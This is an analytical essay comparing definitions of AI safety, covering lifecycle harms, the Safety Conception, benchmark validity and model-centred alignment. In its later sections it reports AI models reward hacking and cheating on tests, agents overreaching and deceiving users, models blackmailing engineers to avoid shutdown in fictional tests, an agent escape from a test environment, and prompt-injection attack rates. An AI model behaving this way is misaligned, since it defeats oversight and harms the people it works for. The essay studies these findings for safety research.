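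A model may learn hateful language or bomb-making instructions from its training data, and developers can filter this material out before training. They can then test the finished model for errors that would matter in its intended setting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes speech-to-text tools that inserted imaginary treatments into patients' medical records. Before a hospital relies on such a tool, clinicians could look for these errors by comparing a sample of its transcripts with the recordings.

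Deployment exposes a system to conditions that its developers may not have considered. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a face-recognition attendance system for Indian schools that can't upload its records during an internet outage, so a government database marks the school as closed. The database's designers could prevent this by having it mark the attendance data as missing instead. People may also use an AI system to deceive others, for example with fake images. A watermark makes such images easier to identify.

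Aggarwal and colleagues include decommissioning in the lifecycle but describe no harm at that stage, and the other wordings don't mention decommissioning. Yet withdrawing a system can hurt people who have come to depend on it. A clinic that switches off its scheduling software may have no one who remembers how to arrange urgent appointments by hand. The clinic could reduce this danger by keeping a manual procedure and practising it.

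Harms are often best prevented at an earlier stage than the one in which they occur. Filtering the training data, for instance, can prevent harm to someone who uses the model years later. Davies and Birtwistle think many harms are best dealt with during development, but add that most governments have little influence then, because the leading developers are in a few countries and often withhold details of their methods.

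### Four types of harm

Davies and Birtwistle wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They use the institute's four types of harm: accidental, misuse, structural and upstream. Their examples of structural harm include a few companies gaining too much market power. Their examples of upstream harm, which they call "supply chain" harm, include poor working conditions, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data or intellectual property.

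These types correspond only loosely to stages of the lifecycle. Upstream harm occurs during development and misuse occurs during use, but an accident can originate at any stage. Structural harm may not belong to the lifecycle of any one system. If every large employer in a city buys the same hiring software, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job at any of them, even though each employer's decision to buy it looked reasonable. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* gives a larger example, AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, which is neither an accident nor misuse. The Safety Conception can include such cases because it refers to harm from AI systems in general, but a company that checks its own product stage by stage could easily miss them.

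The four types also have no obvious place for a system built to do damage, since using it as intended is hardly misuse. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a separate category for this, "harm by design".

Davies and Birtwistle want AI safety to cover all four types. They argue that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international oversight, despite strong evidence that these systems already cause harm. They add that danger doesn't simply increase with capability, since an older, less capable system can cause unexpected harm in a new setting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) reports a national survey in which most people were concerned about a broad range of AI systems, including ones that help to decide job applications and welfare benefits. Public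 concern is a good reason for governments to deal with those systems, though the survey doesn't show that the public would call the problem one of safety.

Supporters of the lifecycle definition also argue that "safety" already has a broad meaning in areas such as food and air travel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) develops the comparison. Britain's aviation regulator, for example, is responsible for value for money and environmental impact as well as safety standards. But it lists these as separate goals, which suggests that an agency can have broad duties without calling all of them safety. The comparison therefore supports broad regulation of AI better than it supports a broad definition of "safety".

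### The healthcare algorithm

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues documented an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. The model is a useful test of the lifecycle approach.

Greater accuracy would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care a year. The white patient receives all of it, but the Black patient receives only $7,000 worth. A model that predicts spending perfectly will score them at 10,000 and 7,000. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone who scores above 8,000, only the white patient will get it. To qualify, the Black patient would have to be ill enough to need about $11,430 of care, because 70% of that is about $8,000.

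The developers had their best opportunity to prevent this when they chose the problem. A doctor might have noticed then that the patients who will cost the most are not always the ones who need the most help. At the data stage, the developers could have compared spending on Black and white patients with the same conditions. Training offered little chance to catch the mistake, since the model was learning to predict cost, as they intended.

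Testing could have revealed the bias, but a comparison of predicted and actual costs would have made the model look good. The developers needed to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, using a measure other than cost, such as the number of chronic conditions. A hospital could have run the same check before deciding which scores would qualify for help. Once the model was in use, the hospital could have followed the patients it had turned down to see whether more of the Black patients became seriously ill.

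Replacing the model would also have been risky. Extra care costs money, so the patients the old model selected might have had higher costs in the new training data. A replacement trained on that data could have favoured the same kinds of patients again.

The developers were already worried about bias and still missed the problem, so listing the stages does not guarantee that anyone will ask the right question at each one. The case shows the value of looking beyond the trained model. It gives less reason to prefer the lifecycle definition to the engineering one, because Kroll and colleagues, who work in the engineering tradition, also treat the choices of problem and measure as parts of an AI system.

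The two definitions differ more over whether to count the harm. *Risk of What?* lists racial bias in access to healthcare among the systemic harms that some people want to include in safety, and it advises against including them. Under the Safety Conception, a project to correct the model would count as AI safety research whether the harm was physical, systemic or both.

### The argument for the Safety Conception

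Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The Safety Conception explains this better than the catastrophe and engineering conceptions.
3. The Safety Conception would also do more to reduce harm.
4. Therefore, it is the best concept of AI safety.

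One objection to the opening premise is that the field doesn't need a unifying explanation. In Tech Policy Press, Victor Zhenyi Wang describes AI safety as a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups work together without agreeing on its definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used "safety" for concerns ranging from civil rights to biological weapons. Wang shows that people can cooperate under a vague label, but such a label doesn't help funders and conference organisers, who still have to decide which projects to accept.

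### Does the definition unify the field?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophe conception unifies the field badly, because most technical AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for detecting unusual inputs, or for making a model harder to trick, have no special connection to catastrophe. Small and large harms may also have the same cause. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They argue that limiting the field to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of its central work.

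Someone who holds the catastrophe conception could reply that experiments on today's models help prepare for more dangerous ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this assumes the lessons will carry over. The reply would also mean that two papers could describe similar experiments but only one would count as AI safety, because only that paper connected its work to future systems.

That would be odd, but the Safety Conception has the same problem. If two teams run identical experiments on detecting unusual inputs, one to prevent harm and the other to sell a more reliable product, only the first is doing AI safety research under that conception. Any definition based on aims will sometimes classify identical work differently, so this objection can't count against the catastrophe conception alone.

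Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the engineering conception accepts only research that uses engineering methods. It therefore leaves out philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, which has long been central to the field. This is a good argument against restricting methods, but Habli's definition doesn't restrict them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that without this restriction the engineering conception would become the same as their own. That isn't quite right for Habli's version, which still depends on whether a risk is acceptable and leaves out harm to data workers.

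They also claim that no broader concept could do better, because it would include projects with nothing to unify them. But "making AI benefit people" is also a single aim, and it covers harm prevention along with much else. The better reason to reject such a broad concept is that it would no longer be about safety.

### Does it reduce more harm?

To support the premise about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the Safe Scenario, researchers choose projects by how much AI harm they expect each to prevent. In the Catastrophic Scenario, they consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, they consider every kind of harm but accept only engineering methods. Each community uses the same criteria to decide which experts to consult as it does to choose projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe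 Scenario would prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some useful projects and experts.

The logic is sound, since someone who picks the best projects from a complete list can't do worse than someone who picks the best from part of it. But this would be true of any restriction on any field. The argument also depends on the community with the broad definition ranking projects by merit, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini include in their description of the Safe Scenario. They make the same assumption about the other communities, which rank projects well within their limits. The argument still needs evidence that adopting the broad definition would make real researchers and funders behave this way.

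Mistakes in ranking projects could reverse the result. Suppose the best projects in a narrow field would prevent 8 units of harm, and its reviewers know the subject well enough to find them. The best projects in a broad field would prevent 10 units, but its reviewers have to compare philosophy papers, bias audits and proposals for licensing models. The narrow field does better if their mistakes reduce the total to 7, but not if they reduce it only to 9. We can't tell from the definitions which is more realistic.

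Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They say work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it had the most merit, which they suspect it doesn't. But they also argue that research on existing systems is much easier to assess. If so, reviewers may prefer it for that reason, even when work on future catastrophes has more merit. The Safe Scenario assumes there is no such bias, but a real research community might have it.

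### One field or several?

The three scenarios also leave out everyone who works outside AI safety. Researchers who study bias keep working when the AI safety community ignores them; they publish at AI ethics conferences and talk to other funders. To find out which arrangement reduces the most harm, we would have to add up what all the fields achieve. Two specialised fields might achieve more than one broad field.

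Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that a field's boundary affects whom funders and politicians listen to. How much this matters depends on how much more money and attention the "AI safety" label attracts. The answer is much weaker where AI ethics has its own funding and access to government.

Some evidence favours specialisation. CSET reviewed AI incidents and concluded that a "one-size-fits-all approach to harm prevention will fall short". Fearnley and Habli, who cite the Safety Conception without taking a side on it, think keeping some distance between safety and ethics could help people assign responsibilities and choose suitable methods. They also warn that merging safety with other good qualities may make it harder to measure safety or see when it conflicts with something else. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether safety engineers can realistically take on moral,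 social and economic harms.

Defining the field broadly may also have political drawbacks. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* argues that early safety work on language models concentrated on racial and gender bias, which made it easier for opponents to dismiss AI safety, including its concerns about unemployment and extinction, as "wokeness". If this is right, combining the subjects has weakened some efforts to prevent harm. But the argument is based on one country's politics over a few years, and a narrower field could just as easily lose the support of people who care mainly about bias.

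On the other side, a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute claims that no safety-critical field has learned more about a tool's safety by drawing on a narrower range of expertise. Davies and Birtwistle add that the choice needn't be zero-sum, since measures such as testing before release help with many kinds of risk. Both points are compatible with specialisation. Britain has separate regulators for nuclear power, food and medicines, and each draws on many kinds of expert.

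A shared aim therefore doesn't require a single organisation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that researchers who study social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, and that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The first recommendation follows fairly naturally from their view, but the second doesn't, just as a hospital's commitment to health doesn't mean that it should merge its heart and cancer departments.

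### Good aims and bad results

The Safety Conception classifies a project by its aim, so it includes work that does no good. A researcher who sincerely tries to make a model less biased, and accidentally makes it more so, is still doing AI safety research. Similarly, a trial of a drug that turns out to be useless is still medical research, and we would learn very little about medicine if only successful trials counted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer the objection by saying that their definition covers only which work belongs to the field, and that whether a project deserves funding is a separate question about its merit.

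A more serious problem is that a company can easily claim to be aiming at safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that under the catastrophe conception, companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation. Under their own conception, a company could describe almost any improvement to a product as an attempt to reduce harm. Fearnley and Habli discuss a form of this, "safetywashing", in which developers present a general increase in a model's abilities as progress on safety. To guard against it, a funder would have to ask for evidence that a project is likely to reduce harm, which the definition does not require.

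The definition also excludes work that prevents harm but has some other purpose. If a company makes its software more reliable only to increase sales, the project isn't AI safety research, even if it prevents injuries.

### Power, legitimacy and justice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their definition covers every moral question about AI. They place much work on power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because questions about who should have authority are not naturally questions about reducing harm. Suppose a council uses an accurate AI system to allocate housing without consulting tenants or letting them appeal. Even if every decision is correct, the tenants can reasonably object to how the council exercises its power.

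They treat justice similarly. In the healthcare case, changing the model so it stops overlooking Black patients would be safety work, while compensating the patients it had already overlooked would mainly be a matter of justice. Research on how to explain an automated decision to the person it affects may also fall outside the field, if its purpose is to respect that person rather than to prevent future harm.

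The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson take a broader view. In the 2023 *Science* article "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", they argue that people use advanced digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. Fearnley and Habli quote their conclusion: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." This sociotechnical view treats technology and the society around it as one system. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites them to support a related claim, that many risks depend on how a particular system works in its setting rather than on what the underlying model can do.

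Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the same article approvingly as an attempt to broaden AI safety, and they count distortions of democracy and the private concentration of power among its subjects. So they accept part of what Lazar and Nelson want. The two pairs still disagree about cases like the housing system, where someone has power without a right to it but has done no obvious damage. If being subject to such power is itself a harm, these cases also belong to AI safety.

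The boundary therefore depends on what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety research mostly takes this for granted, and that work questioning it is often outside the field. As a result, people outside AI safety may settle one of the most important questions about its scope. Davies and Birtwistle would give the people affected part of that decision, because the harms that seem most significant depend on whose safety is at stake.

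### Definitions from Africa and India

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, begin with a definition that covers security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks, but only those from "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. They then adopt a sociotechnical definition that covers significant threats from AI to the security of humanity and the environment. This second definition is narrower than the Safety Conception in one respect, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't require a harm to be significant.

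The sociotechnical definition suits their examples better. In one, Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the government would abuse it. Such a system can threaten people's rights even if it is far from the frontier. Other examples include AI-altered audio that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and dependence on American and Chinese companies for computing infrastructure. Not every example clearly involves AI. Nigeria's request for access to Twitter's systems to delete posts would be censorship whether or not AI was involved.

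Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Without such tests, a developer who finds that a model behaves well in English could still know little about how it behaves for most people on the continent.

Aggarwal and colleagues also think that imported standards miss local harms. For example, Western lists of AI risks leave out caste, but a lending model trained on the financial records of upper-caste city dwellers can treat their habits as the norm for reliable borrowers. The paper's taxonomy contains 37 specific kinds of risk, with examples mostly from education and lending.

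Their rule of thumb about new versions has some surprising results. Malicious deepfakes count as a safety risk because better safeguards could have stopped the system from making them, but autonomous weapons that kill their intended targets don't, because they are working as designed. The taxonomy also doesn't always follow the rule. It includes power cuts that interrupt lessons on electronic whiteboards, which no new version of the software could prevent.

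They exclude the escape of superintelligent systems from human control, economy-wide job losses and the long-term decline of human thinking as too speculative for a database of harms in India's current public systems, though they accept that these possibilities deserve serious study. Their definition would still count a superintelligent system with the wrong goals as a safety risk, because it would have a design flaw that a better version might not have. They leave it out only for lack of evidence, which could change. The Hugging Face break-in, five months after they published the taxonomy, didn't threaten human survival, but it meant that the escape of AI agents from a test environment was no longer speculative.

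## The model-centred definition: making the model behave safely

One response to the Hugging Face break-in is to train models that wouldn't attempt anything similar. The model-centred definition places such work at the core of the field and defines success in terms of the model's objectives and measured behaviour.

Developers can record how a model behaves in a test, but they usually have to infer the objectives it learned in training from its behaviour. A model with the wrong objectives could therefore pass every test if the tests left out the situations where those objectives would make it behave differently.

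### Three ways for training to go wrong

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out to prevent accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of AI systems. They noted that people often called this work "AI safety" in public discussions. They supported research on privacy, security and fairness but treated it as separate.

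Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example. One such fault is giving the robot the wrong objective. Training adjusts a system to score as highly as possible on an objective function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. If the formula rewards only fast cleaning, the robot may knock over a vase in its way. If it rewards the robot for seeing no mess, the robot may disable its own camera. Amodei and colleagues call disabling the camera "reward hacking" because it earns a high score while defeating the purpose of the task.

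Deducting points for broken vases would protect only vases, and no designer can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the surroundings, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing things. A better rule might compare what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing isn't always safe, though, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

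In other cases the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside lost phones. Asking everyone in the office about every object would take too long, so the robot has to learn from a few answers and may learn the wrong rule.

A robot with the right objective can still do damage because it has learned too little. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also take habits that worked in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

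Reward hacking now happens in practice. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, documents it in OpenAI's model o3. On one set of tasks, METR's researchers first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores by hand. When they then read every run of the affected tasks, they found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score.

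Amodei and colleagues write about systems, but their remedies mostly change the objective or the training, so their work fits the model-centred definition. It is also open to Khlaaf's objection that a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe.

### Training and testing today

In the standard form of alignment training, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe it, a developer writes a document that explains how the model should behave, then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples of behaviour that fits the document.

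Developers then test the result with safety benchmarks and red-teaming. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave and can change their approach when an attempt fails.

Red-teaming now happens on a large scale. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and Britain's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Of their 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 succeeded.

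That is a success rate of about 3.4%. The participants were trying to cause harmful behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure an ordinary user's chance of meeting it. A determined attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 97%.

### From a violation rate to expected harm

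Many benchmarks report a violation rate, which is the share of tests in which the model's output was unacceptable. If a model produces k unacceptable outputs in n tests, its violation rate is

V = k / n

The harm it does in the world depends on other things as well. For each context c in which people use the model, let N(c) be the number of uses, p(c) the probability that a use produces an unacceptable output, and s(c) the average harm from such an output, allowing for any safeguards outside the model. The expected harm is

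H = Σ N(c) × p(c) × s(c), summed over every context c

A benchmark supplies at most an estimate of p(c), and only for contexts that resemble the test.

In an invented example, Model A gives unacceptable answers to 1% of test prompts and Model B to 3%, and the rates are the same in real use. Each year, people ask Model A 50 million homework questions and 10 million medical questions, and ask Model B 5 million homework questions and 100,000 medical questions. An unacceptable homework answer does 1 unit of harm, and an unacceptable medical answer does 100.

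Model A's homework answers cause 50 million × 0.01 × 1 = 500,000 units of harm and its medical answers cause 10 million × 0.01 × 100 = 10 million, for a total of 10.5 million. Model B's homework answers cause 150,000 units and its medical answers 300,000, for a total of 450,000. Model A has the lower violation rate but causes about 23 times as much harm, because more people use it and more of them ask about their health.

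Model A is still the safer choice. If all of its users switched to Model B, they would suffer 31.5 million units of harm instead of 10.5 million. A hospital choosing between the two should therefore prefer Model A. A regulator with time to inspect only one company should inspect the one behind Model A, because that model causes most of the harm.

The violation rate is less useful, even to the hospital, if it varies between contexts. Suppose only a few of the test prompts were medical, and Model A did worse than Model B on those. A hospital that relied on the overall rate would then choose the wrong model.

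*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% used pass or fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. It also found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had already identified.

Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that had led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers turn to each chatbot, and it describes exposure to inadequate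 responses rather than observed injuries.

### The case for working on the model

Even so, there are good reasons to concentrate on the model. The developer controls it, whereas a hospital that builds on a general-purpose model can change its own procedures but usually can't change the model's training. Improving the model can also help in every context at once. In the invented example, halving Model A's violation rate would halve its expected harm to both pupils and patients, without anyone having to identify them.

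Making the model behave safely works best when the developer hosts the model and can replace it for everyone. The developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model, which other people download and run on their own computers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, still wants such models to behave well from the start. He says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that someone who hosts one needs to know it has "reasonable alignment built in". That is sensible, because bad behaviour in an open model is harder to correct later.

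Another advantage is that researchers can measure and compare how models behave. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat by finding a way to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 scenarios, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

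The models faced the same scenarios, so differences in the task can't explain such a wide gap. The results are strong evidence that some models are more dangerous than others in a fixed setting. They don't measure how often each model would cheat in ordinary work, where opportunities may be rarer or harder to spot.

Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

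The harm from each violation can also change. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how often models cheat in tests unprompted. It used another model to read the transcripts and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. The Decoder reports that the institute warned that more capable models could do more harm by cheating even if they cheat no more often. In the formula, s(c) would rise while p(c) stayed the same.

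### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the model-centred definition in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) featured in March 2024. Their argument is mainly about misuse:

1. To prevent misuse without blocking legitimate use, a model has to tell them apart.
2. The difference often depends on facts that are not in the request.
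3. A malicious user can keep those facts from the model.
4. The model will therefore help with some misuse or refuse many legitimate requests.
5. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document, but an honest colleague could send exactly the same words. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, and that page is never shown to the model that writes the email. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences because they can check where the link leads.

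Disinformation raises a similar problem, because a model that refused to write anything false could still summarise a true news story that somebody else then puts in a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times more to vaccine hesitancy than false ones did.

They allow some exceptions. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They also say their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, and that aligning and red-teaming models is still useful.

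Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception too, but a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the subject has consented. They agreed, adding that many developers make their models refuse all nude images anyway, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. This correction reveals a gap in the argument. A model that can't tell good uses from bad ones may still be a good place to prevent misuse, provided that society loses little when it refuses both. Society would lose far too much if models refused to write any emails, but much less if they refused to make any nude images.

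Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place for a measure takes skill and care, so O'Keefe considers blanket statements for or against putting safety measures in the model unhelpful.

This is hard to dispute as practical advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede much of it in their exceptions. But O'Keefe has changed the question from whether a model can be safe in itself to whether developers should sometimes make it safer. Better brakes make a car safer, but its safety still depends on the driver and the road. O'Keefe's reply therefore supports work on models without showing that AI safety consists of such work.

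A law teacher commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology made a stronger objection to its title. Terrorists can use planes as weapons, but we still care whether a plane is safe in ordinary use, which depends partly on the plane. Similarly, a model that invents drug doses is dangerous to an honest user. The case against model-level defences is strongest for deliberate misuse of harmless-looking outputs, but the essay's title is broader than that.

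### Agents that see more and act for themselves

The phishing argument assumes the model has information about only a small part of the crime. An agent asked to run a whole phishing campaign might collect the victims' details, write the emails and build the web page used to steal their passwords. It would then have the information the email-writing model lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw such automated attacks, but discussed them as a capability that red teams should detect early so that others could prepare defences.

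Attackers could still hide their purpose by giving the emails to one agent and the web page to another, though this would take more planning and make using agents less convenient. Agents therefore weaken the argument when one agent carries out the whole attack, but not when an attacker splits the work into innocent-looking pieces.

Seeing more context also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or other material an agent reads. More context therefore helps a model recognise misuse only if the model can tell which parts to trust. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers with up to 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. According to iAfrica, Kolter warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

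Agents can also do harm that no user wanted. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. An argument about malicious users barely applies to these cases, and better training is a natural response to them.

However, METR also found that none of the agents had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring, a safeguard outside the model, could have caught every incident. The model's behaviour matters more in these incidents than in the phishing case, but the rest of the system is just as important in both.

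### What safety benchmarks measure

The model-centred definition also needs tests that actually measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks merely measured how capable a model was. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score that captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that they were reversed.

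The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. It was 79% for MT-Bench, which measures how well their answers match human preferences. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics scores in two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, is about 82%. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better ETHICS score and present this as progress on safety.

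Other benchmarks gave different results. Scores on three tests of social bias had correlations with capability between −37% and 33%. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer the user prefers, the correlation was −67%, so more capable models generally did worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of how models tend to act, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. The British institute's work on cheating gives an example of this difference. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

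Ren and colleagues use their findings to define AI safety research as goals that researchers can separate empirically from general improvements in capability. This is a useful test for a funder who wants to pay for work that companies wouldn't do anyway. It works less well as a definition of safety. If a medical model makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it has become better at medicine, patients are safer, even though the improvement is also a gain in capability. A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability tests adds little to what we already know from those tests, but the harm it concerns may still be important.

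Later work supports the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour and found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability. It measured capability by a public leaderboard on which people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues had classified an earlier version of the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, with a 62% correlation with capability. The correlation researchers find between safety and capability therefore depends partly on which of the two they take a test to measure.

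Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability*, asked whether one safety score for AI agents could stand in for another. They examined four benchmarks using models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

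F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Suppose a program labels every record unsafe. It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1, and 52.7% of its labels are correct, so its precision is 0.527. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that produced valid results, even though the program doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

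The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. But it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe, the lowest share of any model, and was among the weakest at resisting prompt injection. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of skill, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe.

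Wang and colleagues don't dismiss the benchmarks. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated 72% with results on a separate test of whether users could trick models into answering harmful requests. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement suggests that they measure something real but narrow. A definition of safety as acceptable behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviour, and in response to what, which one overall safety score can't do.

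### How far alignment training carries over

A developer can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so good behaviour has to carry over from training to new cases. Anthropic's researchers investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), after their earlier work had shown models blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They experimented mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and other older or smaller Claude models.

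They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%.

In another set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, whereas in the test the model faced the dilemma and had to act. Training on this set worked as well as training on the test-like examples, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, and in one experiment it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

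The direct approach was inefficient and, more seriously, improved results on the test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A low violation rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the developer has trained the model on similar tests.

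Training for one kind of use may also fail to cover another. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used ordinary conversations, in which the models had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this largely explains why the models misbehaved as agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations improved the model's behaviour as an agent faster, even though it never needed the tools in those conversations.

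Li and colleagues trained models on documents discussing how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models trained on different documents could learn different values from identical fine-tuning, so the examples alone did not determine which values the models learned.

This is a problem for a definition that includes both objectives and measured behaviour. Two models may behave alike on the examples a developer has checked and differ on the ones it hasn't. Better training can narrow the gap, as Anthropic's results show, but the developer still needs evidence from situations unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of their blackmail and sabotage tests, but say their audits can't rule out that it would take catastrophic action on its own in another scenario.

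## The catastrophe definition: preventing disasters from advanced AI

People who hold the catastrophe definition think AI safety is mainly about the possibility that Anthropic's audits did not rule out. They limit the term to very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI, or at least give such harm most of the weight.

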